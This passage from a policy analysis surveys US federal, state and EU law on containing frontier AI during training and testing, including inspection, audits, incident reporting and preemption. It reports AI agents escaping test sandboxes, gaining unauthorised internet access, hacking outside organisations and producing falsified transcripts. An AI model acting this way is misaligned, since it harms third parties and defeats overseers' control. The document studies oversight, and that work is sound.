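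The charter tells the Force to review how agencies learn about breaches and hacks and to recommend stronger responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It also raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, Hindustan Times reported. The two instructions are in tension because existing authorities could support a reporting duty but not guarantee that it lasts. The president could impose one under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but a later president could drop it just as easily, so a lasting requirement would need Congress.

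Clayton has sounded firmer than the charter. He said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026). He told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible," referring to AI products that hack websites. He cited the visa applications from Anthropic's agents to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reports.

But he also expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as a model. Both agencies talk to the firms they oversee, but they can also examine those firms without asking permission and punish them for what the examiners find. Firms are more likely to speak candidly when they know the agency can examine them.

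The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. In October it demanded incident reports without waiting for that review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The Federal Reserve keeps teams of examiners assigned to the largest banks all year. Anthropic has started a private version of this with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea to the whole industry in the autumn and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators by November, and he now wants legislation to include them.

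Amodei reads the Accord generously when he says that it advocated similar steps. An outside auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the Accord, whereas the point of embedding someone is to have them there day-to-day, including when an alert goes off.

METR's summer review of OpenAI was a short visit after the event, but it gives some idea of what inside access can achieve. Nobody would have discovered the falsified transcripts from California's reporting form. An evaluator who had been at OpenAI since May could have learned about the first unauthorised internet access when staff did, and perhaps argued for stopping the tests.

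How much this helps the public depends on the evaluator's terms. To judge containment, an evaluator has to see test environments and monitoring alerts, including those for models the company will never release. The evaluator also needs to be free to publish a finding or take it to an agency, even when the company would prefer to keep it private. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer negotiates these terms and can change them later. The arrangement also gives federal officials no right of entry, so they learn only what the company or the evaluator tells them.

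### Who has the people to check?

If Congress passed the specimen rule tomorrow, CAISI would be the obvious agency to enforce it, but it is tiny compared with the companies it tests. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, published by Granted AI, a company that helps organisations find grants, puts it at $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two. A developer that only just met the specimen rule's spending threshold would spend an average of about $333 million a year on AI development, 22 times the higher estimate. The rule's maximum fine for fifteen days would cover CAISI's budget for a year.

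Politicians with opposing views on regulation think this is too little. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to write CAISI into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told him at a hearing in January that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Smith (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reported that CAISI was advertising for AI experts in March. It competes for them with companies that can pay far more.

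CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST director less than three weeks earlier, also took charge of CAISI while the department looked for a successor.

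Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted to take over CAISI's role. Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web, which convinced some national security officials that intelligence agencies should evaluate such models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon.

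The Commerce argument is strong as long as testing is voluntary. If Congress made testing compulsory, the companies' willingness would matter less and the intelligence agencies' expertise would matter more.

The intelligence agencies have gained influence since then. The June order put the NSA in charge of sharing the classified results, and none of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders comes from Commerce. In June the press reported that CAISI had instructions to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to the White House, arguing that outside researchers benefit from the published work and that the NSA and CAISI should work together. CAISI has published at least one assessment since those reports. It is on NIST's website and covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after them.

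Testing a model for weapons knowledge may require classified information that CAISI does not handle in its own evaluations. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing environments that no private company can replicate. These resources are valuable if a tester has to compare a model's advice about a nerve agent with what military chemists know.

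To check containment, such as whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, the government needs good network engineers and permission to examine the developer's machines. The engineers would need careful vetting, since they would learn exactly how a company protects its most valuable models. But most of the work wouldn't require classified intelligence, so CAISI could do it if it had the staff and a legal right to enter.

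### Is there a standard to inspect against?

Those engineers would also need to know what counts as a pass. Several NIST projects come close to containment. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) lists one, a set of "control overlays" for securing AI systems. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security measures to one kind of technology, so that an organisation knows which measures apply and how. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that CAISI also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, which covers security, identity and interoperability.

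Security standards usually assume that the attacker is outside the system. In containment, the attacker may be the model itself. Many of the same measures help in both cases, such as blocking network connections and giving each program as few privileges as possible. But they have to be tested differently, because a firewall that keeps criminals out may do nothing about an agent that has taken administrator-level control of an internal service, as OpenAI's agents had by 5 July.

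NIST has also been working on how to respond after something goes wrong. At a workshop on 14 May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides whose subtitle, "Sketching the Problem Space", suggests the work was at an early stage. NIST said the workshop was meant to inform future guidelines. By mid-November, it was listing a CAISI document called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

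The NIST document covers training and evaluation, which laws triggered by a model's release tend to miss. An inspector could use its recommended practices to question a company about its alerts and its plans for responding if a model escapes. But NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, and preparing for an incident may not prevent one. Separate work would be needed to agree on a scale of isolation, such as the 0-to-4 grades in the vendor-backed draft taxonomy.

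The specimen rule's isolation terms are specific enough to apply without a scale. The requirement that an assessor try to break the isolation is harder to specify. An assessor who spends an afternoon with simple tools will certify almost anything, while a skilled team with a month and its own frontier model will find more flaws. Without a standard for how hard assessors must try, two certificates with the same wording could mean very different things.

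### How other industries enforce security rules

Regulators faced a similar difficulty with chemical plants, because no single security design suits every site. Mitch and colleagues included the chemical industry in their RAND study of seven security regimes. Under federal standards introduced in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security sorted high-risk plants into four tiers. Each plant wrote a plan to meet performance standards, and the department reviewed the plan and inspected the site. Officials could not reject a plan just because it left out a particular measure, so a plant could choose its own fences and cameras as long as it met the standards. If a plant did not comply, the department could fine it and eventually order it to stop operating.

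In health care, another sector in the study, federal rules by contrast require hospitals to assess their own risks and protect patients' data, but no official approves a hospital's security in advance. Investigations mostly begin after a breach or a complaint. This approach is reasonable for overseeing thousands of hospitals, but it would suit a handful of frontier developers less well because a fine cannot recover a model that has escaped.

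The RAND study describes four ways to apply such lessons to AI security and rates each one.

| Approach | Who would run it | How they would check | What happens to a company that fails | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new Commerce Department institute, created by Congress | Audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports and government attempts to break in | Correction plans, rising penalties, publicity, suspension of operations | High | High |
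| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that manages federal purchasing | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Correction plans, then loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies, if they form one | Outside audits and regular scans for weaknesses | Correction plans, publicity, loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common system | No common penalty | Low | Low |

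The ratings are the researchers' judgement. They expect the higher-rated approaches to cost the industry more, with government-enforced standards costing the most. The United States is now close to the bottom row. The Accord moves the country slightly towards industry certification by adding an outside assessment, but it issues no certificate that a company could lose by failing.

The federal-use option is the easiest for the current administration to set up, because the White House could start it through purchasing policy without waiting for Congress. CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, to support evaluations of AI that agencies may buy. But Mitch and colleagues warn that a voluntary scheme can't be very strict without driving companies away.

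Several features of the government-enforced model would work well for containment. The rules could be stricter for more dangerous AI, and a developer could design its own isolation as long as it withstood an official attempt to break it. Protection for whistleblowers would be especially useful, since engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised access in May, long before any outsider could have.

Occasional inspections would work poorly for AI containment. A chemical tank will usually still be in place a year after an inspection, but an engineer can open a network connection in a test environment in a minute and forget to close it. Containment inspectors would need continuous access to logs, or a permanent on-site presence like that of nuclear inspectors.

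A working inspection system can also lose its authority simply because Congress lets it expire, as happened to the chemical programme in July 2023. The department still had its inspectors, standards and 16 years of experience, but it could no longer require plants to let inspectors in.

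## What do US state laws require, and can they survive federal opposition?

Congress has never given federal inspectors a right to enter AI laboratories, so the American laws that come closest to regulating containment are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for frontier developers. All three cover some of what a company does with a model before release, but none specifies how well the company must isolate the model.

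### The laws and who must obey them

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is milder than some earlier drafts. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential instead of requiring their public disclosure. A California State Assembly committee noted that one draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

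New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amended version became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That was about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties in the Illinois law start a year later. So in early December 2026, only California's law was binding.

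The three laws use the same thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A laboratory that spends billions on research but sells very little could therefore ignore the reporting duty without risking those penalties. The specimen rule would cover such a laboratory because it uses a spending threshold.

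The definitions may also fail to cover models partway through training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold. But in California and New York, a model is a frontier model only if it "was trained" with that much computing power. On a literal reading, a developer's safety framework need not yet cover a partly trained model. A court might reject that reading, because the same definitions refer to a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

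California added two laws about outside assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) notes that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after signing, unless they set another date.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; summarise risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
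| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The same as New York, plus an annual outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
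| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI systems | Meet state requirements to become a recognised verifier | None for developers that decline an assessment | Government Operations Agency sets up the system | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Meet the standards of a state registry | None for developers that decline an audit | Government Operations Agency runs the registry | Probably 1 January 2027 |

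### The company's plan or the state's standard

An AI law can require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, or it can set the required level of safety itself. Similarly, a fire code could let each hotel write its own fire plan and fine hotels that ignore theirs, or it could require two exits on every floor.

SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 each require a large developer to publish its own framework on ten subjects, several of which bear on containment. These include protecting the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised transfer, responding to critical safety incidents, and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires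 it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so New York has a better case against a vague framework. But a detailed framework can still describe weak containment, such as testing models that can hack in an environment with a monitored internet connection.

A state almost certainly could not use these three laws to punish a company that followed such a plan. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the attorney general can penalise a company for failing to publish or send a required document, making false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. The law does not list having a poor framework as grounds for a penalty.

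An attorney general could try to get around this by arguing that a document without real protocols isn't a framework, since the law defines a framework as a set of "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That argument might work against a sham, but it would be hard to use against a plan that had some safeguards and left out isolation. The legislature also declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put those words in the law's opening findings and did not make them a duty.

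The state could also use the ban on misleading statements to penalise a company that told the public its weak plan kept dangerous models contained. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

California can still use its general laws. SB 53 provides that its duties add to those under other laws rather than replace them, and New York and Illinois have similar clauses. OpenAI therefore can't defeat California's public nuisance claim just by showing that it followed its framework, although a court might treat that as evidence of care. A state could punish weak containment under its general laws, but with no statutory standard to rely on, it would have to persuade a judge that the testing was unlawful.

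Legislators had reasons to let companies write the plans, since engineers haven't agreed on a containment standard and a state agency would struggle to keep a detailed one up to date. But as with federal deception law, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also weaken an existing plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The group adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

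New York has slightly more room to develop its law. The RAISE Act creates a dedicated office inside a financial regulator, charges developers for its running costs, and includes a section on rulemaking authority. However, an agency can normally make rules only to carry out the statute it administers, and RAISE is about publishing, registering and reporting. A rule banning internet access during hacking tests would be hard to justify under the Act.

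### What the laws reveal about internal use

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper examined whether a company could avoid the oversight that legislators intended by keeping a powerful model in-house. They compared SB 53, RAISE, a federal bill, and the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, as these stood in January 2026. They found three kinds of gap: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and too little information for regulators.

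SB 53 and RAISE have been considered the most explicit of the texts about internal use. Both laws require a company's framework to cover how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". But neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff, the model's access to company systems, or how much the company relies on its work. This ambiguity matters less for a hacking test, which may not be "use" at all. OpenAI could argue that its July evaluation was development and that the provisions on internal use therefore didn't apply.

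The second gap arises because companies can change internal models at any time. Both laws call for summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months by default. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it need not disclose anything before the next summary. California lets the company choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

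California and New York both receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither has an independent way to check them. California has no register of covered companies. New York's register will list the companies but not the models they are running.

Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so they could not show how much companies tell regulators in practice, but the events of 2026 support their concern about information. SB 53 might not have revealed the more than 80 loss-of-control incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI, because its quarterly summaries cover only assessments of catastrophic risk and it defines reportable incidents narrowly.

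Arnold and Llerena point out a perverse incentive in reporting duties of this kind. If a company has to report only the assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for them, it can report less by assessing less. They also criticise limits on sharing what the states learn. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't say the same of the internal-use summaries. Illinois follows California on this, whereas New York allows its office to share both. A California official who read a worrying summary about an unreleased model might therefore be unsure whether the law allowed them to alert the federal government.

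Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could define internal deployment by what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or by a measurable limit, such as the total computing power used to run it. A functional test would fit the risk better, but officials would depend on the company's description of what the model does. A numerical limit would be easier to check, but it could cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. The specimen rule avoids most of this problem because its reporting duty covers training, testing and internal use, so nobody has to decide when one becomes another.

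### Could a state-mandated auditor look inside a test environment?

Illinois has gone furthest towards checking what companies report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and may choose a different one the next year, which could still give it influence over the result.

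The company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. It is unclear whether this includes a live test environment. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, and the audit provisions give no express right to inspect premises or computer systems. But the auditor has to determine whether the company followed its own framework. If the company promised in that framework to run dangerous tests offline, the auditor can reasonably demand network settings and logs to check. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which would be difficult from policy documents alone.

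Unlike the specimen rule, the Act does not give the auditor a right to attack the isolation. A developer may also forbid the auditor to copy materials or take notes, and may require the review to happen on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they would make it hard to analyse millions of log entries. State officials receive a redacted report.

The bigger limitation, which the Act shares with the White House Accord, is that the company mostly sets its own standard for containment. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act, which largely means following its own plan. The auditor can recommend improvements to the company's policies "for ensuring compliance", but the company does not have to adopt them. Under an Illinois General Assembly text from before enactment, a company could be fined for failing to get an audit or for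 breaking its framework, but an unfavourable audit was not an offence in itself.

California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are the infrastructure for "a voluntary third-party review system", according to an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. McNerney wrote SB 813, which requires the Government Operations Agency to create a process for qualifying independent verification organisations to assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

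A verifier under SB 813 could examine a test environment only if the developer invited it to, but it could apply a stricter standard than the developer's own plan. The two laws may matter more for the supply of competent assessors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack auditing experience. A California registry could help fill that shortage before 2028. It would also give a legislature a list of people to carry out isolation tests if it later made them compulsory.

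### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could displace all of these laws by statute, but its attempts have failed so far. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) noted that SB 53 followed this failure. At the end of 2025 congressional leaders tried and failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In early December 2026 the state laws still stood, and H.R. 9925, which would displace parts of them, was pending.

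On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. It told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful answers.

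None of this repealed a state law. The Constitution's supremacy clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. It does not list executive orders. President George W. Bush once told state courts to give effect to an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum could not override Texas law, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A presidential order blocking SB 53 would fail for the same reason.

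A president has more power when an order carries out a foreign agreement. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. An international agreement on AI testing could therefore threaten a state containment rule more than a domestic order would.

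Federal agencies can displace state law through regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it also tried to stop states from adopting their own. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected that blanket ban, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate a subject usually can't stop states from regulating it. The FCC has authority over communications by wire and radio, but it would struggle to show that this covers a hacking test inside a company's data centre. The FTC's part of the order is even less relevant because it concerns state laws that require a model to change its answers, which a rule about isolation doesn't do.

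The Justice Department's task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant federal law alone to govern a whole field. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that federal law had occupied the field of nuclear safety, although it upheld California's restrictions on new reactors because the state had economic reasons for them. The nuclear ruling depended on a detailed federal statute, and no comparable federal law covers frontier AI safety, so the administration has little basis for a similar argument. Its stronger claims against the existing state laws may be about compelled speech, because those laws rely heavily on disclosure.

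Even where a lawsuit would fail, the threat of losing broadband funding might persuade a state to give up its AI law. But the law would remain valid until the legislature repealed it, and states could challenge any funding condition that Congress had not authorised. The order did not stop Illinois from enacting SB 315 seven months later, or California from passing its auditor laws two months after that. At the signing in Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", Capitol News Illinois reported.

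The state laws also allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. California may accept a company's compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. New York may do the same but would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would let a federal regime replace more of its Act if that regime also required outside audits. The White House Accord probably would not qualify, because signing it is voluntary.

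Federal officials could also get around SB 53 by contract, because the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon paid for a model under a contract that forbade the company to disclose anything about its testing, the company could argue that it no longer had to tell California if the model escaped during a test. The clause covers only direct conflicts, so an ordinary federal contract would leave the rest of SB 53 in force.

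### Would a state containment rule burden interstate commerce?

Even without a federal statute, the Constitution limits how states can regulate interstate commerce. Courts infer this limit from the clause that gives Congress power over that commerce. A state law that favours local businesses over outsiders is usually invalid. Courts can still strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

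A state version of the specimen rule would not favour local companies, and in California it would mostly burden them. The objection that it would control work in other states is harder to answer. A company based in San Francisco might run its tests on computers in Texas, and it would probably use the same isolation procedures everywhere.

The Supreme Court made this objection harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to treat a law as invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

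But California was regulating pork sold in California. An unreleased model isn't sold anywhere, so a state that wanted to require its containment would need another connection. California has one whenever the engineers who design and run a test work there. Illinois would have a weaker claim over a test that Californians run in Texas on a model no customer in Illinois will use. New York's legislature limited RAISE to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which helps protect the Act from challenge but leaves out purely internal models that a company keeps elsewhere.

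Conflicting state standards would cause more serious trouble. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks. Arkansas required straight ones, and almost every other state allowed them, so truckers could not cross the country without changing mudguards. AI developers would face a similar problem if one state required them to keep complete test logs for five years and another required them to delete logs containing dangerous hacking instructions. Simple isolation rules are less likely to conflict, because a company can comply with several states' rules by following the strictest.

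The law's benefits would count in the state's favour, because AI agents that escape from a laboratory can break into the computers of a hospital or bank in the same state as easily as one abroad, and states have traditionally made laws to prevent break-ins. A judge would also consider whether a less burdensome rule could achieve the same benefits. California could improve its chances by regulating only tests that its residents run or that use computers in the state, and by accepting another state's certificate of isolation if the standard was at least as strict. A developer could then avoid the rule by moving both its computers and its staff out of the state, though this would be expensive.

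## Do the European Union or other governments already have the power?

The European Union regulates companies wherever they are based by setting conditions on access to its market of about 450 million people. A developer would find it much harder to give up that market than to move its engineers out of California. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for the most capable models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules with fines since 2 August 2026. For a model on sale in Europe, these rules come closer to a containment requirement than the American state laws do. Lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model that a US company tests at home and never sells in Europe.

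### Which models fall under the strictest rules

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, seriously affecting the EU market or public health, safety or society.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a law firm's summary, describes two ways for a model to qualify. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

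A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble notes that companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. The Commission could therefore learn about a model during training, if the developer accepts that the Act applies.

### What developers must do

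Article 55 of the Act sets out four duties for these models. RGPD's *Article 55* lists three: testing the model for systemic risks, reporting serious incidents without undue delay, and assessing and mitigating risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The fourth, described in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), is protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

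Article 55 is relevant to containment because the word "development" appears in it. However, it doesn't mention sandboxes or internet connections, and its duty to mitigate covers only risks large enough to matter to the EU as a whole. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company, where its agents reached five customer datasets, was too small to count.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign and said that the Code went far beyond the Act.

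The safety and security chapter treats a model that tries to smuggle out its own weights as an insider threat, like a dishonest employee. The protections it lists include background checks on staff and sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security measures are mainly meant to keep the weights from getting out, so a company could guard its weights well and still leave its agents a connection for downloading software. The agents could use that connection to attack someone else's computers.

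Companies that sign the Code also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But Kwon and Casper point out that the Code lets each company define what is acceptable. A company could decide that its own premises are a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

The Code also covers internal use. A company must report how it has used each model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains new tools. However, Kwon and Casper found that this detailed report is due only when the company places the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, the Commission mainly receives the company's general safety framework, which the Code calls a "high-level description".

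The Code is much stronger on incident reporting. A company that signed has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack or the model's escape with its weights. Kwon and Casper read this duty as covering a model's whole life, even if the company never releases it. Unlike California's law, the Code doesn't require the company to find deception, injury or a billion dollars of damage before the duty applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

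### How the Commission can enforce the rules

The Commission usually starts by requesting information from a company under *Article 91* of the Act. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API (an interface that other software uses to query it) or by other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold talks with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. But the article does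 not expressly let inspectors enter the company's premises or examine its network, so they could find out how well a model hacks without seeing the sandbox.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a company restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A company that ignores the request can be fined, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

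Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not with Article 55. To require better isolation, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Alternatively, the company could offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

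The Commission also has no clear power to stop a test. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would not end experiments on it in San Francisco. The Commission could argue that a pause in testing is a "mitigation measure", which it may request after an evaluation. The company would probably reply that Article 93 lists the most drastic measures separately and that all of them concern the market.

Fines are the European Commission's strongest power. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. The Commission only has to show that the company was negligent, so its case would be easier to prove than one under the main American hacking law, which requires proof that someone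 intended the access.

The table compares EU law with the specimen rule, for a model that the Act covers.

| Part of the specimen rule | What EU law provides |
|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | A duty to mitigate risks from development; sandboxes in the Code, with alternatives allowed |
| Certificate from an outside assessor | Outside evaluation of many models under the Code, but no required attack on the test environment |
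| Inspection at any time | Documents and access to the model on request |
| Report within 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, for companies that signed the Code |
| Order to suspend training, testing or internal use | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
| Fine of up to $1 million a day | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the Commission has done so far

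The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

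Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the second set of questions to the Act's scientific panel on 9 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

On 14 October, Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin cautioned that The Next Web had not independently verified the Euronews story. The requests may be the August ones or later ones.

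Developers probably had to answer the first requests, though this is also slightly unclear. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, according to Mondaq. But under Article 91, which covers models, the company "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine a company that fails to do so.

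As of early December, there were no public reports of the Commission fining a developer, evaluating a model without the developer's consent or requesting a measure. OpenAI could challenge a fine over the Hugging Face attack by arguing that the Commission cannot penalise it for what it did before the Commission had the power to fine. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but that power began about three weeks after the attack.

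### Does the Act apply to a model that never enters the EU market?

In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

The EU AI Act may cover some AI that developers use only internally, because it applies to AI systems, which combine one or more models with the software and tools that let them act. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". It also applies to people in the EU who use a system at work, and to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. A developer with a European office could therefore come under the Act by giving staff there an internal coding agent.

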